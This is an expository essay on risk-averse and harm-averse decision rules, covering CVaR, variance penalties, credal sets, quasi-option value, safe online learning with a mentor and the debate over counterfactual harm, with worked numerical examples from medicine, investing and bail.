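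Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to language models in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They object to limits on average harmfulness because many very safe answers can offset a few terrible ones. They first tested an older CVaR method on a small model, with an automated scorer rating how safe its answers were. The model averaged 8.5 on its worst fifth of answers (higher is safer) after training on the worst 10%, but only 5.6 after training on the worst 90%, which is close to the ordinary average. Training on the worst 10% also gave the better score over the worst four fifths, 9.1 against 8.7, so caution did not visibly reduce performance on this task. When the task was to write positive film reviews, training on the worst 10% raised the score for the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst four fifths from 0.89 to 0.79. Scores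 varied by about 0.25 between repeats, so that drop could be noise. Their new method trains one model whose users can choose τ for each request, and it did nearly as well as separate models trained for each τ.

Training on variance is harder. Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread and found that the variance-based ones made updates unstable. Gini deviation, which uses the absolute difference between pairs of results rather than the squared difference, performed more consistently. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) still penalizes variance but caps the estimated spread before subtracting it from an action's value, so that repeated updates settle on one answer.

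Exponential utility suits programs that learn one step at a time, because they can compute a long plan's certainty equivalent from those of its later stages. CVaR lacks this property. A plan with the best CVaR at the start may no longer have it halfway through, once chance outcomes have changed which cases are worst.

A step-by-step learner keeps an estimate V of how good each state is. After each action, it compares V with a target, which is the reward it just received plus its estimate for the next state. Let δ be V minus the target. The usual loss, δ²/2, moves V toward the average target. Most earlier methods instead tried to move V toward the certainty equivalent by using the squared difference between e^(−αV) and e^(−α × target) as the loss. For small errors, that loss is roughly e^(−2αV) × δ²/2, so its size depends on V as well as the error. With α = 0.02, the multiplier is about 2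 billionths when V is 500 and about 485 million when V is −500. As a result, the learner learns almost nothing from an error in a good state but changes wildly after the same error in a bad state.

Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, recommend a loss based on a formula from audio processing:

(e^(αδ) − αδ − 1) / α².

The loss depends only on the error δ, so the level of V no longer matters. The average loss is lowest where E[e^(αδ)] = 1, and solving this for V gives −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−α × target)], which is the certainty equivalent. The loss is also asymmetric. With α = 0.02, overestimating by 100 produces almost four times the loss of underestimating by 100. The program becomes cautious because of this asymmetric penalty, which is measured from its own estimate and involves no default.

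In a test on hedging a stock option, every run with the older loss failed when α was 10, and every run with the Itakura-Saito loss converged. In a simulated warehouse, the Itakura-Saito loss beat the older one and matched a third loss that is correct only for normally distributed results.

### Chance in the world and doubt about the model

So far the probabilities have been known, and the only risk has come from chance. A hospital that has only a trial to estimate from is also unsure of the probabilities. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that a program needs protection against both chance and this uncertainty, since a CVaR calculated from the wrong probabilities can leave out the disasters it was meant to guard against.

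They represent doubt by a credal set, the set of all probability models that fit the data reasonably well. For each policy, the program finds the model in the set that makes its bad results worst. It then chooses the policy and threshold v that minimize

v + (1/τ) × max over models of E[max(0, L − v)],

where L is the loss. This is the CVaR formula for losses, with the least favourable model filled in. Unlike the worst-case rule of Petrik and colleagues, it doesn't subtract the default's value.

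Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated car that has to plan a route from old records. A short route crosses three hazardous squares, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it end in a crash. Its average reward is 20.4, while a long detour always earns 14. The records include 1,000 visits to each safe square but only 1 to 50 visits to each hazardous one.

A planner that maximized the average reward almost always took the short route and crashed in 27% of drives. A planner that used CVaR over the worst 10%, with crash rates estimated directly from the records, also drove into the hazard when there were few visits. If nobody has crashed on a square, its estimated crash rate is zero, so the planner finds no bad cases to avoid. The planner with credal sets never crashed, however few visits there were. After eight visits without a crash, its set still included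 crash rates of up to 21%, and after twenty, up to 9%.

This safety reduced the average reward by nearly a third. A supporter of equal weights would add that a crash scored only −8. If it had scored −32, a planner that knew the true probabilities and maximized the average would have taken the detour. That rebuts the argument for CVaR in this example, but the planner would still need the true probabilities. The credal planner also relied on good records of the detour. Even with 1,000 crash-free visits to each square, its worst-case estimate of the total chance of a crash there was 4.6%. With far fewer visits, it might have rejected the safe route as too uncertain.

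In a second simulation, a program decided whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty was 20 for sending home a patient with sepsis and at most 2 for the right treatment. The training data held only about 6 of the 120 sepsis patients with unusual symptoms. Compared with an ordinary program, the credal one reduced the average penalty for the worst 10% of decisions from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the overall average from 1.63 to 1.97. Using CVaR without credal sets also reduced the worst penalties, but it sent nearly everyone to intensive care, at about three times the average penalty. With 30 of the unusual patients in the data, the ordinary program's worst 10% already averaged 7.4, so the credal sets helped less.

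### Alice's investment

Alice's AI assistant, described earlier, can multiply her investment by any m from 0 to 20, make the trade that is certain to add $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If the assistant leaves the investment alone, its return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100.

If an assistant penalizes variance, multiplying by m scores 100m − 10,000βm². The best m is 1/(200β), or 20 if that value is above the limit of 20. The trade scores 110 − 10,000β, and cancelling always scores 80.

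| β | Best m | Score for best m | Score for the trade | Score for cancelling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 | 250 | 100 | 80 | multiply by 5 |
| 0.002 | 2.5 | 125 | 90 | 80 | multiply by 2.5 |
| 0.003 | 1.67 | 83 | 80 | 80 | multiply by 1.67 |
| 0.004 | 1.25 | 63 | 70 | 80 | cancel |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50 | 60 | 80 | cancel |

As β rises, the assistant lowers m from 20 to 1.6, then cancels once β passes 0.003125. Richens and colleagues describe it as willing to reduce Alice's investment, but with these numbers it never picks an amount between zero and her original stake. It also never makes the trade. The trade always scores 10 more than leaving the investment alone, but a bigger stake scores higher than the trade when β is low, and cancelling scores higher when β is high. CVaR leads to the same problem. The assistant cancels if it considers only the worst 40% of outcomes or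 less, and multiplies the investment by 20 if it considers a much larger share.

A harm-averse assistant compares Alice's return with what she would have earned in the same market if it had done nothing. The trade leaves her $10 better off in every market, so it does no harm and scores 110. Multiplying the investment by more than 1 does harm only when the market return is negative. Counting positive returns as zero, the average shortfall below zero is $8.33, so the score is

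100m − 8.33λ(m − 1),

where λ is the extra weight on harm. At m = 20 this is 2,000 − 158λ, which is higher than 110 as long as λ is below about 11.9. The assistant therefore multiplies by 20 at low λ and makes the trade at high λ. Shrinking or cancelling the investment lowers the average and also does harm whenever the market does well, so it always scores less than the trade. Alice's expected return never falls below the original $100.

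Richens and colleagues conclude that Alice may care whether the market or her assistant caused a loss. But the example is weaker evidence against penalizing variance than it looks. Alice chose to invest when she could have kept her $80. If she scores gambles by mean minus β times variance, she would do that only if 100 − 10,000β were above 80, so her β must be below 0.002. An assistant that used her β would never cancel the investment. It would pass up the trade in favor of a larger stake, which she would prefer.

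The harm-averse assistant can also be reckless. Unless it counts losses almost 13 times as much as gains, it multiplies her investment by 20. Her chance of losing money stays at 16%, but her average loss in those cases rises from about $50 to about $1,050. Many investors would want protection from that even if they didn't care who caused it.

### When there is no good default

Alice's assistant can calculate harm by looking up the market return afterwards, but a hospital can't look up how a patient would have fared under a different treatment. Variance and CVaR depend only on the results of each choice taken separately, so a randomized trial is enough to estimate them, as Richens and colleagues accept for all objectives of this kind. Measuring the worst outcomes still takes a lot of data when the fraction is very small, since the worst 1% of a 275-patient trial is about three people.

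Leaving out the default also helps when no default is acceptable. A chatbot asked about an overdose, for example, has no standard answer whose results would be good enough. A CVaR objective gives bad scores to both a dangerous default and an equally dangerous alternative. However, Richens and colleagues proved that such an objective can lead to needless harm if the world changes.

In the running trial example, this view gives no additional reason to reject the new drug. With a cure worth 1 and anything else 0, the variance is 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.2484 for the new drug and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the old one, so the new drug has a higher average and slightly less spread. CVaR over the worst 10% of patients is zero for both drugs, because those patients stay ill under either. Over the worst half, it is 0.08 for the new drug and zero for the old. With only two possible results, exponential utility always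 favours the higher cure rate. A hospital that judged the new drug by the lowest cure rate in its 95% interval would keep the old drug, because 48% is below the old drug's 50%, but a larger trial could settle that doubt.

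## The view that choices that cannot be undone call for waiting or asking

Some people think irreversible choices, such as removing an organ or flooding a valley, call for more caution than reversible ones, such as a hospital's choice of drug. They say this applies even to someone who counts gains and losses equally, because acting now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

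Suppose an irreversible act has an equal chance of being worth +10 or −8. On average it is worth 5 − 4 = 1, so someone who has to choose now or never should act. But suppose they could wait a year and learn which result the act would have. They would then act only if it was +10, so waiting is worth 5 on average, or 4.5 if a benefit that arrives a year later counts for 90% as much. Either value is higher than the 1 they would get on average by acting now.

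Acting now and waiting both offer a half chance of gaining 10. Acting now also carries a half chance of losing 8, an average loss of 4, whereas waiting loses only 0.5 to delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says that one should invest only when deferring costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

The answer changes if the act is reversible. If someone could undo the bad result at a loss of 0.5, acting now would be worth 5 − 0.25 = 4.75, which is better than waiting. With these numbers, acting now is better whenever undoing the bad result means a loss of less than 1.

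### Quasi-option value

Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied wild land that someone could develop now or later but never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

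Quasi-option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the difference between choosing after learning and choosing before:

E[ max(value of acting, value of not acting) ] − max( E[value of acting], E[value of not acting] ).

In the example, someone who chooses after learning gets 10 or 0, for an average of 5, while someone who chooses before learning gets max(1, 0) = 1. The difference is 4, or 3.6 after the 10% discount for delay. The difference can never be negative, because people can ignore what they learn.

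Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the full decision rule. Acting now is best only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value,

where the simple option value is what the chance to act later would be worth if nobody learned anything in the meantime. Here that is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The act's net present value is 1, which is less than 3.6 + 0.9, so it is better to wait.

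Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 today, and next year the price will settle permanently at 150 or 50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, a factory built today brings in 1,100 on average, for a profit of 100. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a half chance of making 650 and otherwise makes nothing, a prospect worth 295 today. A firm that builds today gives up the option to wait, so Dixit and Pindyck count that option's value as part of the cost of building.

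Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the same as the quasi-option value. Traeger shows that the two can differ, because Dixit and Pindyck's measures only how much better waiting is than the best now-or-never choice. In the first example, it is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, while the quasi-option value is 3.6. Both lead to the same decision when used correctly.

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the information it brings is imperfect. Suppose a year's wait brings only a test that is right 60% of the time. The act is worth 2.8 after a good result and −0.8 after a bad one, so it makes sense to act only after a good one. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.26, still more than the 1 from acting now. If the test is right only 55% of the time, the act is worth 0.1 even after a bad result. The test is then worthless because neither result would change the decision, and acting now is better.

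There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues. Uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but this mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn before committing accounted for more than 75% of what respondents would pay.

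### Why a heavier penalty is no substitute

Someone who waits for these reasons can look as if they weight losses heavily. If the chance of the good result is p, acting now is worth 10p − 8(1 − p) and waiting is worth 9p, so acting now is better only if p is above 8/9, or 0.89. If waiting were impossible, the threshold would be 0.44. By the formula given earlier, someone with K = 10 who could not wait would also have a threshold of 0.89. If a year's delay halved the benefit instead of reducing it by a tenth, the threshold would fall to 0.62, which corresponds to K = 2. In this kind of example, the apparent K is 1/(1 − discount factor), although the real K is 1 throughout.

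The two kinds of caution can lead to different choices. If waiting would teach them nothing, a person with K = 1 acts at even odds, because 1 now is better than 0.9 later, while a person with K = 10 still refuses. If waiting would reveal the result, it is worth 4.5, but a person with K = 10 who treats the choice as now or never turns it down for good and gets 0. A designer who penalized an AI agent for every irreversible action could lose the same 4.5, unless the agent dropped the penalty once it had learned that the result would be good.

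### Rejecting, adopting or gathering data

In these examples the information arrives by itself. A hospital usually has to pay for it by running another trial. Epanomeritakis and Viviano work out when this is worthwhile. After the first trial, their hospital can reject the drug, adopt it for good, or pay c for a second trial and then decide from both. It looks for the rule with the smallest worst case, over all possible true effects d, of

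(size of d) × P(wrong final choice) + c × P(running the second trial).

With K = 1, the best rule has two cutoffs at equal distances from the default. The hospital adopts the drug if its estimated effect is at least τ standard errors above the default, rejects it if the effect is at least τ standard errors below, and otherwise runs the second trial. If the second trial is free, τ is infinite and the hospital always runs it, and τ falls as the trial's price rises.

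The usual significance cutoff of 1.96 is the right τ only if gathering more data causes very little loss. For a second trial as precise as the first, that loss would have to be 0.15% of a standard error, which in the running trial is 0.0045 points, or 45 cures per million future patients. The new drug's estimate is only 1.33 standard errors above the default, so a second trial is worth more than it would be at 1.96. By the same formula, it breaks even at a loss of about 260 cures per million.

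Epanomeritakis and Viviano also add Tetenov's loss weight K. The rule keeps its form, but the two cutoffs are no longer equally far from the default, and the combined results of both trials have a separate cutoff. The table shows the first-trial cutoffs for a Bayesian hospital with no prior opinion of the drug. These are easier to calculate and show the same effects. The second trial is again as precise as the first.

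| K | Trial costs 3 cures per 10,000 patients: reject below / adopt above | Trial costs 30 cures per 10,000 patients: reject below / adopt above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% / 53.8% | 48.5% / 51.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% / 55.3% | 49.0% / 53.2% |
| 10 | 47.5% / 56.7% | 49.7% / 54.9% |

A higher K raises both cutoffs but raises the upper one more, so the hospital gathers data over a wider range of results. A higher price brings the cutoffs closer together, and if data is too expensive to buy, they merge into a single cutoff like Tetenov's. At 54%, the hospital with K = 1 adopts the drug at either price. With K = 3, it runs the second trial at the lower price but adopts the drug without it at the higher price. With K = 10, it runs the second trial at either price.

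The calculation leaves out what patients lose while the second trial runs. Epanomeritakis and Viviano think this is reasonable if the delay is short compared with the time the decision will last, but the loss can easily exceed the price of the trial. Suppose the hospital's choice will last 20 years and the second trial takes one of them. If the hospital keeps the old drug for that year, it gives up an expected 4 points for a twentieth of its patients, or 0.2 points overall. That is nearly eight times what the second trial is worth at K = 1. The hospital can avoid most of this loss by adopting the new drug while the trial runs and switching back if the results are bad, but only because adopting a drug is reversible.

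### Why optimism fails

Some learning programs have no separate trial to consult and must learn from their own choices. Many of them follow a principle called optimism under uncertainty, which means assuming that a little-tried action is good and trying it. This works well when every mistake is small. If no try can lose more than 1, a program that tries each of ten actions ten times loses at most 100, or an average of 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds. But if one try loses a million and no round can gain more than 1, the program needs at least a million good rounds to make up for it. If the try destroys the vehicle the program was driving, the program has no more rounds in which to recover the loss.

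Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a problem they call Heaven or Hell in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A program can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo that choice.

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the program regularly starts afresh, or that it can get from any situation to any other. Some researchers judge a program only by how well it does after its past mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a program that has entered Hell counts as a success, since every action there is equally bad.

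### Learning when to abstain

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a program that receives a description of a situation as n numbers in each of T rounds and chooses to abstain or commit. Abstaining earns 0. Committing means following a policy the program already has, which earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. Unlike Chow's rule, which has one fixed penalty for every error, this setup doesn't limit how bad an error can be, though gains and losses still count equally.

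The program can learn safely only under several assumptions. Similar situations have similar rewards, with the rewards of two situations a distance x apart differing by at most L times x. Committing is beneficial in one fully familiar situation, from which distance is measured. Situations arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and the program is given L, T and the noise level of the rewards.

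A single optimistic try can be ruinous. Liaw and Plaut give a case in which the reward falls steadily with distance and very distant situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite. A program that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. But never committing can also lead to high regret. If there are T rounds and every situation is at distance T, committing might gain 1 each round or lose about LT each round. A program that never commits may miss a total gain of T, and one that commits once to find out may lose about LT, so no program can guarantee that its regret per round will shrink.

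Their algorithm takes a middle course:

1. Draw a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T.
2. Divide the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Always abstain outside the region.
4. Inside it, commit and record the rewards. Once a cube's average reward is below zero by more than the margin of error, abstain there for good.

So the program is still optimistic inside the trusted region. It can be, because one try there can lose at most roughly L × ln T, apart from noise. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 9L.

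Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise. The first part covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers benefits missed outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, so regret per round eventually approaches zero.

The bound can take a very long time to become informative. A program that never commits has a regret of at most T, so the bound is useful only when it is below T. If we ignore the constant and set L + σ² to 1, the first part alone drops below T after about 25 million rounds when n is 1, and after about 10²⁰ rounds when n is 2. The program may do much better in practice than this worst case. Liaw and Plaut also note that a long enough run could make up for any error in their model. Losing T in one round ruins a run of T rounds, but not a much longer one.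 Errors that no run could make up for would need a different model.

### Asking a mentor

A program can get past some of these limits if it can ask someone who knows what is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, score each action by its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Multiplying these chances gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run, so even a 99.9% chance in each round leaves only a 37% chance after 1,000 rounds. The program never sees these chances and learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

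Their first result is that a program that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the program learns nothing about one section by asking about another. It never asks about most sections and has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over a long run these risks add up to a near certainty of catastrophe.

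The program can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weight of those that mispredict the mentor's answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, which keeps mistakes rare. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar situation, which keeps each mistake small. This limit on the size of mistakes depends on what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, the assumption that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably also applies to one of 3.1 millimetres.

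As runs get longer, the added chance of catastrophe and the share of rounds that include a question both approach zero. The number of questions can still be large. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million rounds is 100,000 questions if one number describes each situation and about 720,000 if ten do.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result on avoiding catastrophe to programs that must also earn rewards in a world with traps, where they can't start again and may never see the same situation twice. It compares the program's rewards with those of a mentor who started from the same place, so if the program falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, the rewards it misses in every later round count against it. On average, the program's rewards still approach the mentor's, and it asks questions less often over time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer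 AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method, in which the program hands control to a mentor when its own uncertainty makes acting risky. The paper proves that, for any sufficiently simple kind of event, the program won't cause one on its own before a mentor has. Nobody can run this program as defined, and the paper leaves to future work the problem of finding a version that computers can approximate.

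All these guarantees depend on the mentor, because a program that matches a reckless mentor will be reckless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no one can supply a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the program. Liaw and Plaut add that there may be too many AI systems for each to have a human supervisor, which is why they study programs that have to work without one.

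### When waiting is no safer

Waiting can be irreversible too. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, writes that "All losses are irreversible, simply because time is linear." If a government delays drilling for oil by five years, nobody gets the oil in those years. Waiting for better climate science saves money that a country could not recover once spent, but it also lets greenhouse gases build up, and these may stay in the air for centuries. Sunstein therefore contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", in which a country cuts emissions early to keep its later options open.

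This objection defeats any rule that treats doing nothing as automatically safe, but not the calculation, which can include permanent losses from both acting and waiting. In the first example, waiting is better by 3.5, so it remains the right choice unless the delay causes more than 3.5 in harm. A surgeon unsure whether a tumour is dangerous can compare the harm of a needless operation with the harm of letting the tumour spread for another month.

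However, the calculation needs a common scale, so quasi-option value doesn't capture one concern about irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that some people who call a loss irreversible mean that it is different in kind, as when a species dies out and no amount of money or other wildlife would replace it.

It is also possible to wait and learn nothing. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. In the first example, waiting would then be worth 0.9, less than acting now. Liaw and Plaut's program has this problem in every round, because when it abstains it never observes what committing would have earned. It learns only by committing where a mistake would be tolerable, and it never finds out whether it was right to abstain outside the trusted region. Someone who recommends waiting therefore has to say where the information will come from.

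## Is it coherent to judge a choice by what would otherwise have happened?

Only one of the six views, the one that counts harm to individuals separately, compares a patient's outcome with what the same patient would have had under another treatment. Critics say that anyone who chooses this way will sometimes make circular choices or pick a needlessly dangerous option. They rely mostly on two examples, one about guns and one about tuberculosis.

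### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, compare two revolvers that each hold one bullet. One has six chambers and kills a player with probability 1/6. The other has seven and kills with probability 1/7. Anyone who had to play would pick the gun with seven chambers. But suppose the six-chamber gun is the default, and saving a life counts half as much as taking one, so that K is 2. If a player's result with one gun has nothing to do with their result with the other, 42 players divide like this:

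| | Lives with seven chambers | Dies with seven chambers |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with six chambers | 30 | 5 |
| Dies with six chambers | 6 | 1 |

Switching to the seven-chamber gun saves six players and kills five who would have lived. The score for switching is

0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

so someone following the rule keeps the deadlier gun, and seven of the 42 die instead of six. A large K isn't needed for this. Any K above 6/5, or 1.2, gives the same result, and 1.2 was also the limit for switching drugs in Population 2.

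Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the assumption that each player's fate with each gun is fixed in advance. They would treat it as a matter of chance and calculate the player's probability of survival with each gun before applying the unequal weights. Switching guns raises that probability from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain of 1/42. The player therefore switches even if the gain counts half. No player's chance of survival falls, so the extra weight on harm doesn't apply.

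They contrast the guns with a snakebite. Suppose a bite kills one person in six, and an antidote always neutralizes the venom but itself kills one person in seven. The arithmetic is the same as for the guns, yet a doctor who hesitates to give the antidote looks less foolish. The antidote may kill only people with a certain allergy, in which case the doctor would kill particular patients who would have survived the bite. In roulette, by contrast, nothing about the player determines which of the two guns would fire.

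### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, raise a different problem, which appears once there are three treatments and more than two possible results. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The results run from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Treatment | Result for some patients | Result for the rest |
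|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent infection (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

The hospital switches from one treatment to another if at least as many patients would do better as would do worse. No trial can show how one patient would fare on two treatments, but trial results limit the possibilities. Half of the patients on strong antibiotics recover, which is a better outcome than any untreated patient has, so at least 50% do better with strong antibiotics than with nothing. Up to another sixth could do better, if everyone who would have died untreated gets resistant tuberculosis instead. The same reasoning gives the other ranges.

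| Switch | Share who do better | Share if the outcomes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong | 50–67% | 58% |
| From strong to weak | 50–67% | 58% |
| From weak to none | 67–83% | 69% |

The hospital therefore moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. If each switch costs money, it can keep paying forever and only return to where it started. Economists call this a money pump. The hospital's preferences are intransitive, meaning that it prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C.

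Sawant and Stensrud point out that this rule ignores how much better or worse a patient does. Escaping death counts no more than recovering without nausea instead of with it. They recommend a definition they call interventionist harm, because an experiment that assigns treatments is enough to measure it. On this definition, a treatment is harmful if

E[utility under the treatment] − E[utility under the default] < 0.

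Each treatment then has one average, and ranking them by average can't produce a cycle. If the utilities are the numbers 1 to 6, all three treatments average 3.5, so no switch does harm.

Under this definition, the ranking of the treatments depends heavily on the utilities. If the six results are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come out best with an average of 6, and no treatment comes out worst with 4.2. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud say that the right numbers can produce any order. A hospital that avoids the circle this way has to decide how bad resistant tuberculosis is compared with death, which it didn't have to do when it used the head count.

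The example also applies to fewer people than it might seem to. Richens and colleagues measure harm by the size of the loss, and when K is at least 1, their rule allows a switch only if the average gain is at least K − 1 times the average harm. No switch can then lower average utility, so a series of switches can't bring the hospital back to its starting point with a loss at every step. In the tuberculosis example, where the averages are equal, a hospital with K = 2 would stay with whatever treatment it already used, which is a strange way to choose a treatment but doesn't expose the hospital to a money pump.

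### Adding "instead of" to the options

Koch, Imai and the economist Tomasz Strzalecki reply to both examples in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns someone who ranks gambles and satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: they can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: their preferences never go in a circle.
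- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 40% chance of A to a 40% chance of B when the other 60% is the same in both cases.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, a small enough chance of C instead of A doesn't put A below B.

Someone who satisfies the four axioms ranks gambles as if by expected utility. People usually apply this theorem to results that actually happen. Koch and colleagues apply it to descriptions that include the decision and every potential outcome, so "died, but would have lived with the other gun" is a different result from "died, and would have died with either". The theorem still holds, so someone satisfies the axioms on this larger set if and only if they maximize the expected value of some counterfactual utility.

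The circle of treatments disappears because "strong antibiotics instead of nothing" and "strong antibiotics instead of weak ones" are now separate options. Each option's score is the share of patients who do better than they would have on the alternative, assuming the outcomes are unrelated. No treatment instead of weak antibiotics scores 0.69, strong instead of none and weak instead of strong both score 0.58, and the three reverse choices score 0.42, 0.42 and 0.31. These scores give an ordinary ranking of the six options. The circle returns only when somebody drops the "instead of" and tries to rank the treatments themselves from pairwise choices, which Koch and colleagues call a menu-dependent projection.

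However, a hospital that has to pick a treatment needs a way to rank the options themselves, without the "instead of". A consistent ranking of the longer descriptions won't recover what it spent going round the circle. Koch and colleagues offer a second method, the context-dependent projection, which scores all the options together. For example, the hospital could score each option by how many of the other two it beats for a patient on average. Strong antibiotics then score 1.00, weak antibiotics 0.89 and no treatment 1.11. This removes the circle, but the hospital treats nobody. If weak antibiotics didn't exist, it would compare only the other two options and prescribe strong antibiotics. Koch and colleagues accept that a preference between two options can depend on a third in this way. A patient could fairly object that their access to a drug that might cure them shouldn't depend on whether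 there is another drug they will never take.

One argument for counterfactual utilities is that people seem to have them. In a classic experiment, most people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If utility depends only on the money received, these choices conflict, because the second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. Koch and colleagues show that a utility with a penalty for regret, the pain of having passed up a better result, can explain both choices. In the blog post *Problems with the "Do no harm" principle in the presence of uncertainty*, Gelman accepts that counterfactual utilities can make sense as psychology, but not as a guide to how institutions should decide.

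Koch and colleagues apply the roulette numbers to a bail decision to show that judging a choice by what would otherwise have happened can also be sensible. A judge can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may keep the person in jail until trial. Of those released, 5/6 are not rearrested, compared with 6/7 of those given bail. Under the same assumptions as before, bail prevents six rearrests for every 42 people but causes five others. The judge might well prefer release, because with bail the state would be coercing people and making some of them worse off.

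That conclusion is reasonable, but the judge doesn't need a counterfactual utility to reach it. Bail burdens people whether or not it changes what they do, and it lowers the rearrest rate by only 2.4 percentage points, or one person in 42. A judge who thought imposing bail was as bad as a 3% risk of rearrest would release everyone even while counting gains and losses equally. Koch and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary utilities, which can also favor the six-chamber gun if the other gun costs enough to use. The bail example therefore shows that the recommendation can be sensible, but not that it is sensible because of what would otherwise have happened.

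### More deaths, chosen consistently

Satisfying the axioms doesn't rebut the complaint that more people die, since someone who wanted as many deaths as possible could satisfy all four. The axioms test whether preferences are consistent, and they are a weaker test than usual on the larger set, because preferences between options with longer descriptions have fewer chances to conflict.

Koch and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They think a statistician should find the best decision for a given utility and let the people responsible for the decision choose the utility. Dawid and Senn would not leave that choice open, because they find it hard to see how a rule under which fewer patients recover could be ethical. Gelman, responding to the axioms in May 2026, was glad that Koch and colleagues had used the roulette example but still did not see the appeal of such utilities.

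Both sides can agree on how many people die, so this part of the dispute is about values. As with Population 2, refusing to kill five people to save six is consistent, but it is harder to defend on behalf of a player who only wants to live.

Sarvet and Stensrud also raise an objection about accountability. If a hospital tries to save as many lives as possible, outsiders can count the deaths and see how it did. If it gives extra weight to patients who would have lived on another treatment, nobody can count those patients, and patients never learn whether they were among them. A government that regulated medicine this way would impose what Sarvet and Stensrud call "an unverifiable metaphysics" on people who may not share it. The objection matters more for a regulator than for a patient choosing for themselves, because the regulator owes others an account of its results.

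Defenders of counterfactual harm reply that courts already reason this way. In American malpractice law, a doctor is liable only if the injury would not have happened "but for" what the doctor did. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that, on one reading of the cases, this test requires near certainty that the patient would be injured with the treatment and fine without it. If both are certain, the injury rate for patients of that kind is 100% with the treatment and 0% without it, and an experiment could measure those rates. On that reading, the law gives little guidance about a drug that helps some patients and harms others when no one can tell which patients it will harm.

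### Where the two sides agree

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes the weighted rule as a generalization of the rule Dawid and Senn defend, since both choose the treatment with the higher recovery rate when K = 1.

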